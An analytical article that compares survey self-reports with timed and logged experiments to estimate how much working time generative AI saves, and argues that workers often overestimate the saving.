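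The individual answers match less well than the totals. In the RPS of November 2024, 41% of users reported saving three hours or more, compared with 30% in the Census survey. Excluding Census respondents who saved nothing or lost time raises the 30% only to 35%. The surveys are 16 months apart, so the gap could reflect a real change. People already using AI at work in 2024 may have been keener on it, or had jobs that suited it better, than those who started later.

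### What the agreement is worth

The Census Bureau recruited households by letter and the other survey used a paid panel, so the two are unlikely to share exactly the same bias. Both groups could still have been unusually enthusiastic about AI to the same degree, since both surveys relied mainly on online questionnaires. But the matching results make it less likely that the Census figures are an accident of who replied.

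The agreement between the two surveys is evidence that many workers hold the same belief about how much time AI saves them, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because both surveys rely on the same kind of guess. If a chatbot saved the typical office worker one hour but that worker believed it saved two, both surveys would report two hours, and so would a third survey that asked the same question.

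The RPS allows one modest test of whether people's answers are consistent, though consistent answers can still be too optimistic. Respondents report how many days they used generative AI and for how long each day, from which the researchers estimate that AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Since respondents saved 2.2% of hours, they saved about 20 minutes for each hour of using AI. A figure of two hours would have been hard to believe. Heavier users also report larger savings, as expected. In November 2024, a third of daily users reported saving at least four hours, compared with 11.5% of people who had used AI on only one day that week.

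### The European Central Bank's higher figure

On 26 August 2026, the European Central Bank published results from its Consumer Expectations Survey, which questions about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro-area countries. The share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*. The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of the median working time, which implies a week of about 39 hours.

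ECB economists António Dias Da Silva, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann, who wrote up the results, estimated that AI saves about 3.8% of working hours across the whole workforce. They multiplied 7.7% by 48.8%, the share of workers who both used AI and saved time with it, according to the explanation quoted in Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe*.

This calculation uses the median, but a total requires the mean. If five people save one, two, three, four and 20 hours, the median is three hours, but together they save 30 hours, an average of six each. The ECB economists describe their distribution as highly skewed, with a few users reporting very large savings, so their 3.8% is probably lower than what the respondents' answers add up to. If users saved four hours on average instead of three, the overall figure would be above 5%.

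The results by task show the same pattern. Workers who use AI to write or debug code reported the largest saving, almost eight hours a week, but they make up only about 8% of all workers. Data analysis, automating routine tasks and making audio or visual content also brought relatively large savings. Searching for information and writing are far more common uses but save less time. *La IA prometía reducir la jornada laboral de los empleados*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports savings of four to five hours a week for these two uses and about seven hours for managers, the occupation that saves the most.

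Even the tasks with small savings come out above the median of three hours, most likely because these figures are means, which the heaviest users pull up. Each figure may also include all the time a person saves with AI, on any task. Someone who uses a chatbot for both writing and research would then appear under both with the same total, and adding the tasks together would count those hours twice.

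A few heavy users, such as the coders, can account for much of the total time saved. If 8% of workers save eight hours each, that averages 0.64 hours per worker across the whole workforce, or 1.6% of a 39-hour week. This would be more than two-fifths of the ECB's 3.8%.

### Why European workers report larger savings

Comparing the ECB's 3.8% with the 2.3% from the Census answers understates the gap between the surveys, because the first figure comes from a median and the second from a mean. In the Census survey, the median worker who had used AI in the last week saved about an hour and a half, or 3.9% of a 38-hour week, and 33% of all workers used AI that week and saved time with it. Multiplying these two percentages, as the ECB did, gives 1.3%, about a third of the European figure.

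The remaining gap exists because more European workers said they saved time with AI, about 49% compared with 33% of Americans, and because the median European user saved three hours, twice as much as the median American user.

Some of the first part arises because the surveys count different groups of users. The American 33% includes only people who had used AI in the last week, while the ECB's 52% probably includes people who use it less often. In a later round of the ECB's survey, in August 2026, only 44% of workers used AI at least weekly and around 18% used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Xataka's claim that half of euro-area workers use AI every day is therefore wrong. The 52% is more comparable to the 55% of American workers who told the Census Bureau that they had used AI on the job at all. If only the 44% who used AI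 at least weekly had saved time, the ECB's method would give 3.4% of working hours, which is still far above 1.3%.

The larger number of hours in the ECB survey is harder to explain. An accountant in Lyon has no obvious reason to save twice as much time as one in Ohio who uses the same chatbot, so the difference is more likely to come from the questionnaire than from the population. Press coverage of the ECB survey doesn't reproduce the question, so this explanation is partly guesswork. Coders averaged eight hours, which suggests that respondents could report large savings as actual numbers, whereas the American options end at "more than four hours". People who are unsure of an answer often treat the options as a hint about what is normal, so a worker who can't decide between three hours and six may choose three if anything above four looks extreme. The wording would also matter if the ECB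 asked about a typical week, because people may think of a week in which AI was especially useful.

Other surveys have produced much larger numbers. According to BetaNews' *AI delivers time gains but people are still key to productivity*, the staffing company Adecco surveyed 37,500 workers in 31 countries, who reported saving an average of two hours a day, or ten hours over a five-day week. Census respondents who used AI in the last week would average ten hours only if those in the top group each saved about 59 hours a week. The top group has no upper limit, but no plausible value for it can reconcile the two surveys. For American workers, the Census figure deserves far more weight because it comes from a random sample of addresses and a question about one particular week.

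## Which workers and which tasks account for the savings?

About 6% of American workers probably account for half of the time AI saves. This estimate is based on the Census answers and assumes that workers who saved "more than four hours" saved eight on average. The Census Bureau hasn't published hours saved by occupation, education, sex or age, but in other surveys, graduates, people in well-off households, managers and computer specialists save the most time.

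### What the Census survey shows about use

Thirty-seven percent of all workers told the Census Bureau they had used AI to search for information or technical help. Writing and generating ideas were reported by 32% each, interpreting, translating or summarising information by 31%, and administrative tasks by 27%. CBS News also reports 21% for data analysis, 16% for tutoring or training and 12% for customer support, with smaller shares for code, medical care and logistics.

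Those eight shares add up to 208%, and only 55% of workers have used AI on the job, so the average user named nearly four tasks. The Bureau asked about hours only once, for the whole week, so nobody can tell how much of a worker's saving came from each task. The shares also partly reflect how common each task is, and few people use AI to write code because few people write code at all.

Workers with more education are much more likely to use AI. Among graduates, 46% use it for interpreting, translating or summarising, compared with 25% of workers with some college or an associate's degree and 16% of those with a high-school education or less. The gap is narrower among people who already use AI at work. Of these, 75% of graduates had used it in the last week, compared with 62% of those with some college and 59% of those with a high-school education or less.

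Men were more likely than women to have used AI to search for information (42% of male workers, 31% of female workers) and to summarise or translate (34% and 28%). The difference in daily use was larger. Among AI users at work, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the last week, although roughly seven in ten of each had used it at least once.

Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, about 42% of the men and 25% of the women had used it every day. Daily users in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) reported saving more time, so the men in the Census survey probably saved more time on average than the women.

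Age mattered less than gender. The gap in daily use between younger and older users was six points, less than half the gap between men and women. Workers aged 18 to 49 were more likely than older workers to use AI for four of the five most common tasks, but for writing the difference was only 34% to 29%, and for searching there was no statistically significant difference.

These figures all describe AI use. The Census Bureau article doesn't report hours saved for any group, so it can't show whether graduates or men save more time when they use AI. The public-use file would allow that comparison, but nobody seems to have published it. The sample should be large enough for a simple version. If the roughly 3,100 last-week users were split evenly between men and women, and the design effect were 2, a gap of about three percentage points in the share saving more than four hours would be hard to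 attribute to chance.

### How concentrated the savings are

The published answers show how unevenly the hours saved are spread. The table uses the same midpoints as the estimate of total hours, and again uses three possible averages for the group with no upper limit.

| Time saved last week | Share of all workers | Share of hours saved, if top group averages 5 hours | If 8 hours | If 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
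| Less than one hour | 9.6% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| One to two hours | 11.9% | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Three to four hours | 5.8% | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| More than four hours | 5.8% | 41% | 53% | 62% |

The columns of hours add up to slightly more than 100% because the few workers who lost time reduce the total.

Even if each worker in the top group is counted as saving only five hours, that group accounts for 41% of the savings. Together with the three-to-four-hour group, it accounts for about 70%, though the two groups make up 12% of workers. A quarter of the workers who had used AI in the last week saved less than an hour, and doubling their savings would barely change the total.

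### Northeastern University's survey

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey. Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 adults online between 21 June and 11 August 2026, and 20,275 of them were working. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

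Lazer and colleagues also valued each hour saved by the worker's household income. The top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value. But household income is a poor guide to what an hour of someone's work is worth, since a part-time receptionist married to a surgeon would count as a high earner.

The Northeastern and Census surveys found similar shares of AI users, but the Northeastern answers imply more time saved than the middle Census estimate. In the Northeastern survey, 45% of workers used AI at least monthly and another 10% had tried it once or twice. Together they make up 55% of workers, the same share that had ever used AI on the job in the Census survey. In the Northeastern survey, 9% of workers saved at least eight hours and another 24% saved at least one, so the average was at least 0.96 hours per worker, compared with the middle Census estimate of 0.88.

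The two surveys give similar estimates of how many people use AI, so the difference probably comes from their questions about hours. The sample could also contribute, because Northeastern recruited people from online panels and filled quotas for age, gender and race in each state. Enthusiasts could have been over-represented among the heavy users without changing the number of users much. The survey is more useful for comparing groups than for estimating a national total.

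| Group | Share of all workers in the group who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High-school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Ages 18–24 | 25% |
| Ages 25–44 | 39% |
| Ages 45–64 | 28% |

Workers with more education are more likely to save time with AI mostly because more of them use it. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% used AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of those who had finished only high school. Dividing the share of workers who saved at least an hour a week by the share who used AI shows that about 80% of users with a graduate degree saved that much time, compared with about 67% of users with only a high-school education. If high-school graduates used AI as much as people with graduate degrees, but the same 67% of users saved an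 hour, about 49% of all high-school graduates would save that much. If their level of use stayed the same but 80% of users saved an hour, only 24% would.

The Census article's broad groups may hide differences between workers of different ages. Workers under 25 were the least likely of the three age groups to save time, but the Bureau grouped them with people in their thirties, who were among the most likely. Young people may use chatbots constantly outside work but have jobs, such as serving customers, in which a chatbot can do little.

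Savings also rose steeply with seniority, according to Lazer and colleagues. Senior workers tend to be older than 25, better educated and better paid, so the differences between groups overlap. The gaps in the table therefore can't be added together, and none of them shows the effect of one characteristic alone.

About a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer, and 83% of those saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users. The training may have helped, but employers also have more reason to train people whose jobs suit AI. A firm that taught its analysts but not its warehouse staff to use a chatbot would produce the same gap even if the training had no effect.

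### Differences between occupations and industries

The RPS asks workers about their jobs as well as their hours, so Bick and colleagues can publish the share of work hours saved in each occupational group. The table shows ten of the groups. Its last column is the average from the third quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026.

| Occupational group | Share of work hours saved, Q2 2026 | Four-quarter average |
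|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Management | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Business and financial operations | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Education and library | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Production | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Food preparation and serving | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Healthcare support | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Personal care and service | 0.9% | 1.1% |
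| All workers | 2.2% | 2.0% |

In a 40-hour week, 4.8% is almost two hours and 0.9% is about 22 minutes. The figures depend on how many people in a group use AI and how much time each user saves.

The table gives averages because a single quarter can mislead. Each round of the RPS includes about 3,500 workers, or roughly 160 per occupational group if the 22 groups were equally large, and only some of them use AI. In personal care, the share of hours saved rose from 0.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 0.9% in the next, according to Bick and colleagues. Hairdressers and childcare workers are unlikely to have taken up AI and dropped it again that quickly. The ranking at the bottom of the table therefore means little, but the gap between computer specialists and service workers is too large and steady to be due to chance.

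A small group can also save a lot of time per person but contribute little to the national total. If one worker in 25 had a computer or mathematical job, that group would account for only about 9% of the hours saved, even with time savings of 4.8%.

Savings by industry follow a similar pattern. Bick and colleagues found that workers in professional, scientific and technical services saved 3.9% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, and those in finance and insurance saved 3.3%. Workers in the information industry, which includes publishing and software, saved 4.1% in the first quarter. Savings were much lower in accommodation and food services, at 1.6%, and in "other services", such as repair shops and hair salons, at 1.3%.

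In *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry*, Poleg averaged results over three quarters for each of 20 industries to reduce noise. Savings were 3% to 4% in information, company management, professional services and finance, and around 1% in public administration, utilities, mining and hospitality. Industries rank in nearly the same order in the Northeastern survey, where 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance, 50% in professional services, 26% in health care and 20% in hospitality.

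### Text, data and code

The obvious explanation is that generative AI saves time in jobs that consist largely of working with text, data and code, because it can work on those. The RPS tests this task by task. Workers see the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from O*NET, a job-task database sponsored by the US Labor Department. They then pick the tasks they do and those that AI regularly helps with. Bick and colleagues combined the answers of nearly 14,000 workers from August 2025 to May 2026.

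Among workers who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used generative AI to do it. The share was the same for preparing research reports and 58% for analysing data to find trends. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients or presenting menus to customers. By occupation, use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers.

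Computer specialists save more time than other workers, and this could be mostly because more of them use AI. About 80% of programmers and software developers use generative AI at work, compared with 45% of all workers, a ratio of about 1.8. Over the last four quarters, computer and mathematical workers saved about twice as large a share of their hours as the average worker. By this rough comparison, each AI user in the group saves only slightly more time than users elsewhere.

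Clerical work doesn't fit the explanation, even though jobs such as medical secretary involve handling text all day. Bick and colleagues used earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up to predict that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 17% did. The share was 8% for receptionists, against a predicted 54%, and 18% for bank tellers, against a predicted 52%. The economists suggest that confidential records, compliance rules and fixed procedures limit AI use, and that some of these workers may have weaker technical skills or little incentive to try it. The same reasons may explain why public administration, which also involves a lot of paperwork, is near the bottom of Poleg's ranking.

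These barriers may be weakening. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of hours saved in office and administrative support almost tripled, from 0.7% in late 2024 to 2.0% in the second quarter of 2026, with only one small dip.

AI use on the job was also surprisingly high in some occupations, including construction equipment operators (61%) and laundry workers (49%). The economists point to the freedom these workers have over how they do their jobs. The high rates could also be due to chance, because the analysis includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With only 20, a result of 61% would have a 90% margin of error of about 18 percentage points even in a simple random sample.

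Workers' jobs still don't explain most of the differences in their AI use. Bick and colleagues found that the task accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, while adding a separate term for each worker raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for almost everything they can, while colleagues with the same duties don't use it at all.

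The small contribution of age, sex and education is consistent with the gaps in the Northeastern survey. An 11-point difference between men and women is large for a comparison of averages but accounts for only about 1% of the variation between individuals.

Experience seems to explain part of the difference between these workers. Among current users in the same occupation, those who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks, out of the 4.7 tasks the average worker does. Early starters may have been keener to use AI, but the economists also found that workers whose other tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for a given task. If using AI for some tasks does teach people to use it for others, the savings should gradually spread to more workers.

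### Widely used doesn't mean time-saving

A task's contribution to the total time AI saves is the product of three quantities: the task's share of all work, the share of people doing it who use AI, and the share of their time on it that AI saves them. If a task makes up 10% of all work, and 60% of the people doing it use AI and save 5% of their time, it contributes savings of 0.3% of all hours. A task that makes up 2% of work contributes the same amount if 30% use AI and save half their time. Bick and colleagues estimate the first two quantities for each task, but not the third.

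The European Central Bank found that coding saved far more time than searching or writing, which suggests that the time saved per use varies a lot by task. Searching for information is the most common use in the Census survey, but many searches may save only a few minutes each.

Some evidence on individual tasks comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses. The survey covered ten common kinds of knowledge work. Among people who do each task, 57% used AI to design computer systems or software, 46% to analyse data, 39% to read work documents and 25% to maintain records.

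Using AI often didn't save time. Workers said a task took less time than before in 37% of cases where AI helped with part of it, and in 53% of cases where AI did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer, perhaps because working with AI was slow, or because people did more of the task or did it better.

Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the Census survey, in which 86% of people who had used AI in the last week saved time and 3% lost it. The Census survey asked about the whole week, so someone who uses AI for four tasks can report a saving after saving time on only one, even if another task took longer. Epoch AI also compared tasks with how long they used to take, while the Bureau asked about the same week without AI.

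Some savings may not appear in anyone's answer. One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now handles at least one task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis. A manager who now gives her spreadsheets to a chatbot instead of an analyst may save the analyst several hours of work but none of her own time. If asked how many more hours she would have needed without AI, she could correctly answer none.

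## Can workers tell how much time AI saves them?

Often they can't. In most of the studies that compared workers' estimates with timed or logged work, people thought AI saved them more time than it did. In one experiment, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The error varies too much between jobs to correct the Census figures, but the true saving in March 2026 was more likely below the estimated 2% of work hours than above it.

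### Where an estimate can go wrong

The Census Bureau asks workers to compare their actual week with an imagined week without AI. Few people time themselves, so even their memory of the actual week is partly a guess.

Workers most easily forget to count the time they spend writing prompts and correcting the results. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mistake in three experiments with 2,691 people in all. The tasks were small, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. Some participants predicted how long a task would take alone and with a chatbot, and others did the tasks while the researchers timed them. The first group expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to rule out chance.

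Participants expected a task to take 99 seconds without AI, close to the actual 94. But they expected it to take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86, including 49 spent writing the prompt. Someone who did fifty of these tasks in a week would expect AI to save them 46 minutes, but it would save about six. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

These people guessed in advance, whereas Census respondents looked back on work they had done. But experience may not improve people's estimates much. In another of the experiments, people who had just used AI were less likely than others to think the next tasks would be quicker without it. They chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had just worked alone.

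Workers may overestimate how much time AI saves them because they mistake less effort for less time, as *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests. A task can take a long time and still feel quick if the chatbot does the tiring part.

Rounding could make an answer too high or too low. Someone who saved 50 minutes may report an hour and move up a bracket, while someone who saved a few seconds on each of 40 emails may overlook that time. Workers who want to look efficient overstate their savings, but probably not by much in the Census survey, since no employer sees the answers. This is a bigger concern when employers ask staff about a tool they have just introduced.

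Work that nobody would have done without AI also raises the total, even when the worker answers correctly. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Someone who worked three times as fast all week would have to report to the Census Bureau that AI saved 80 hours in a 40-hour week.

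### Developers who were slower than they thought

METR had already run the experiment that casts the most doubt on such answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and completed 246 of them, which took two hours each on average. For each job, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

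Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers' final estimate is similar to an answer to the Census question, because they were looking back over a period of work and judging how AI had affected their time. If a job needed 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed this was 20% less than usual would have put the usual time at 149 minutes. He would have told the Census Bureau that AI saved him half an hour, when it had actually added 19 minutes.

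The 19% also comes from the programmers' own records of how long they spent on each job. But noting how long a job took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken, and the researchers had screen recordings as well, which help to explain the slowdown. With AI allowed, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing what it produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

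The programmers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Their forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the real times for jobs done with AI and 0.59 for jobs done without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The study covered only sixteen people, and the confidence interval around the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. They also knew their code unusually well, having worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so the programmers had a lot of knowledge that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other programmers, let alone to other jobs. The misjudgement is more relevant here than the slowdown, because it doesn't seem specific to people who know their code well.

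People can also underestimate how much time AI saves them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026). The task was short, self-contained and well suited to AI.

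### What newer tools changed

The AI models in METR's trial were more than a year old when the Census Bureau surveyed workers. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, which can complete a whole programming task with little supervision. The experiment covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

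Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. Jobs took them an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the 47 newcomers was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one never finished any of the tasks he had to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

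Given the follow-up experiment, the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more. The follow-up also doesn't show whether programmers still misjudge the effect as badly as they did in 2025.

METR's survey of technical workers gives some reason to think that a few of them overstate how much AI changes the value of their work. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about that value. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

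Agents also make work harder to time. A programmer may work on something else while an agent runs for 40 minutes. She could log 40 minutes for the agent's job, or only the five she spent giving instructions and checking the result. Some participants told METR that they struggled to decide what to log in such cases. The Census question avoids part of this problem because it covers the whole week, however many agents were running at once, but it is harder to imagine a week without agents than one job without a chatbot.

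### Timed work in offices and call centres

Most people who use AI at work aren't programmers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment with ordinary office staff, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, picked at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI tool built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's software recorded what everyone did for six months. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

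Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. Many people with access rarely used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who used it in at least half the weeks, and found a cut of 3.6 hours. Workers answered about as many emails as before. Time spent in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in Teams, the meeting software. Workers who like the automatic meeting summaries might well report a saving that the logs don't show.

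Even logged figures depend on what researchers decide to count. Dillon and colleagues treated emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session, so someone who checks the inbox every ten minutes all morning is counted as spending the whole morning on email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so their measured email time could have fallen by more than the time they actually spent reading and writing. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that people who used the tool spent only half an hour less a week reading email. The two reports may also define users differently, but a sevenfold gap between their estimates is a reason not to treat any logged figure as the true one.

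Companies can time nearly everything in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced gained little speed and did slightly worse work.

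A 15% gain is large by the standards of the Census survey. An agent who spends 40 hours solving customers' problems with the assistant would have needed 46 hours without it. She would be right to report saving six hours, which puts her in the "more than four hours" group. High answers are therefore believable in jobs where AI helps with the main task all day.

A similar assistant had a much smaller effect at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early 2024 experiment with 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Over four weeks and about 2.6 million chats, agents with access identified problems 8.2% faster, but whole chats were only 1.1% shorter. Agents used the suggestions in about a fifth of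 chats, and they still had to wait for sellers or other departments to approve a refund. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change.

The two Alibaba figures suggest another way to misjudge a saving. The assistant worked at the start of a chat, where an agent could easily see the time it saved. But in a 40-hour week of chats, a 1.1% saving comes to about 26 minutes, or five minutes a day, which only a very attentive person would notice.

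### Doctors' estimates and computer logs

METR knew of only one field experiment, its own, in which participants also estimated what the researchers were measuring. Medicine offers some useful comparisons, although they aren't experiments. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the notes, and hospital record systems log how long doctors spend on those notes.

One study that Lobentanzer reviews covered 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. Almost the same share of last-week users in the Census survey said AI had saved them time. The scribes did save time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every ten-point rise in the share of visits in which a physician used one. But the physicians' impressions had no overall association with the changes in the logs, so individual physicians couldn't tell how much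 time they had saved.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii for three months from December 2024. Among the 45 who used the scribe most, logged time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, from 66 to 53, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Charting outside office hours fell by 3.6 minutes a day, though that could be chance. The clinicians themselves reported a much bigger change. Before the trial, 25 of the 79 said they spent eight hours a week or more on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards six did.

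The survey covered all 79 clinicians, but the logs covered only the heaviest users, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Some of the exaggeration seems to come from the "before" answers. Even if everyone had meant the lowest number of hours in their category, those answers would average 3.4 hours a week, while the logs show about 2.3 hours over five working days. The "after" answers are consistent with the logs. Clinicians may have remembered their evening work before AI as taking longer than it did, and anyone who answers the Census question also has to picture a week without AI. The clinicians also felt far less rushed, and their scores for mental demand fell by 46%, which fits the idea that people can mistake relief for saved time.

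How much time an AI scribe saves also depends on whether the measurement covers only documentation or the whole consultation. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, outside observers timed family doctors' consultations and found that documentation took 42.7 seconds less with a scribe, but the consultations as a whole were no shorter.

### The British government's trials

From the end of September to the end of December 2024, 12 British government organisations gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports as its main result that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff estimated the saving themselves in a survey near the end of the trial, which received 7,115 answers. They picked a range, and the Service used the middle of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. About one in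 six noticed no clear saving.

Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 2.2 hours over a five-day week, close to the middle estimate of 2.3 hours for Americans in the Census survey who had used AI that week. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimated a lower saving of 19 minutes a day from a statistical analysis of its own part of the trial.

The civil servants had more reason than Census respondents to give a high estimate of the time saved. Their employer was deciding what the tool was worth, and 82% of them said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

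The Department for Business and Trade also took part but asked for more detail. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), its staff kept a diary for a week, and 300 people agreed to let the department analyse theirs. For each use of Copilot, they noted how long the task took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the result, and whether they would normally have done the task at all. The department counted the time as lost when they hadn't used the result or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

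These corrections cut the average saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing documents. Making images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. Only simple jobs like writing emails stayed the same, at 0.2 hours.

The department didn't publish a weekly total, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff recorded it, then dividing by 300, gives about 4.6 hours per person. Removing unused results lowers this to 3.9 hours, and also removing tasks that people did only because AI made them possible lowers it to 2.0. The last step arguably removes too much, since it treats even useful new tasks as a waste of time. But it shows how much of a reported saving can come from these tasks, and the Census question doesn't correct for them.

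The department checked the diaries by watching six people do short tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored each result out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
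| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With only 11 sessions, one slow typist could change a row, so the table isn't enough to reject the diary results. Both sources show that Copilot is good at summaries. For data analysis, the diaries show a saving even after the corrections, but in the timed sessions the people with Copilot took longer and made more mistakes. The diaries show a saving of about 12 minutes per email, compared with 13 seconds in the timed sessions.

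### What self-reports are good for

Some timed savings are also too high, because the timing leaves out the work of fixing errors. In the slides task, Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but someone would have had to redo their work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of loss. If a worker trusts an AI *m* times as much as it deserves, she stops checking its work too early. She finishes sooner, but once the errors she missed are counted, she has lost *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes, where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If finding an error takes ten minutes and she trusts the AI twice as much as she should, the loss is about three minutes. This is a theoretical result, and the paper's one experiment used AI reviewers, not people.

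Experiments are also narrow and slow. The ones above cover programmers, office staff at large firms, support agents and doctors, so they provide little evidence about teachers, shop managers or electricians. Alibaba's experiment ended in February 2024 and Microsoft's in October, so both tested tools that few people would choose now. The Census survey covered workers in every kind of job, and its results came out within five months. METR also found that experiments become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

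Workers don't always say that AI saves them time. In the Census survey, 13% of those who had used AI in the previous week reported saving no time or losing time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), about half of the workers who had used generative AI in the previous week saved close to no time, and a few reported working longer because of it. The average saving was 3.8% of their working time, lower than the 5.5% in the Real-Time Population Survey.

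Self-reports could also measure growth in time savings correctly even if they misstate the amount saved. If workers always claimed twice the true saving, the rise from 1.4% to 2.2% of work hours in the Real-Time Population Survey would really be a rise from 0.7% to 1.1%, which is still an increase of about half. This holds only if workers keep exaggerating by the same factor. Yu and colleagues found that using AI made people's judgement worse, so the exaggeration could grow as more people use AI every day.

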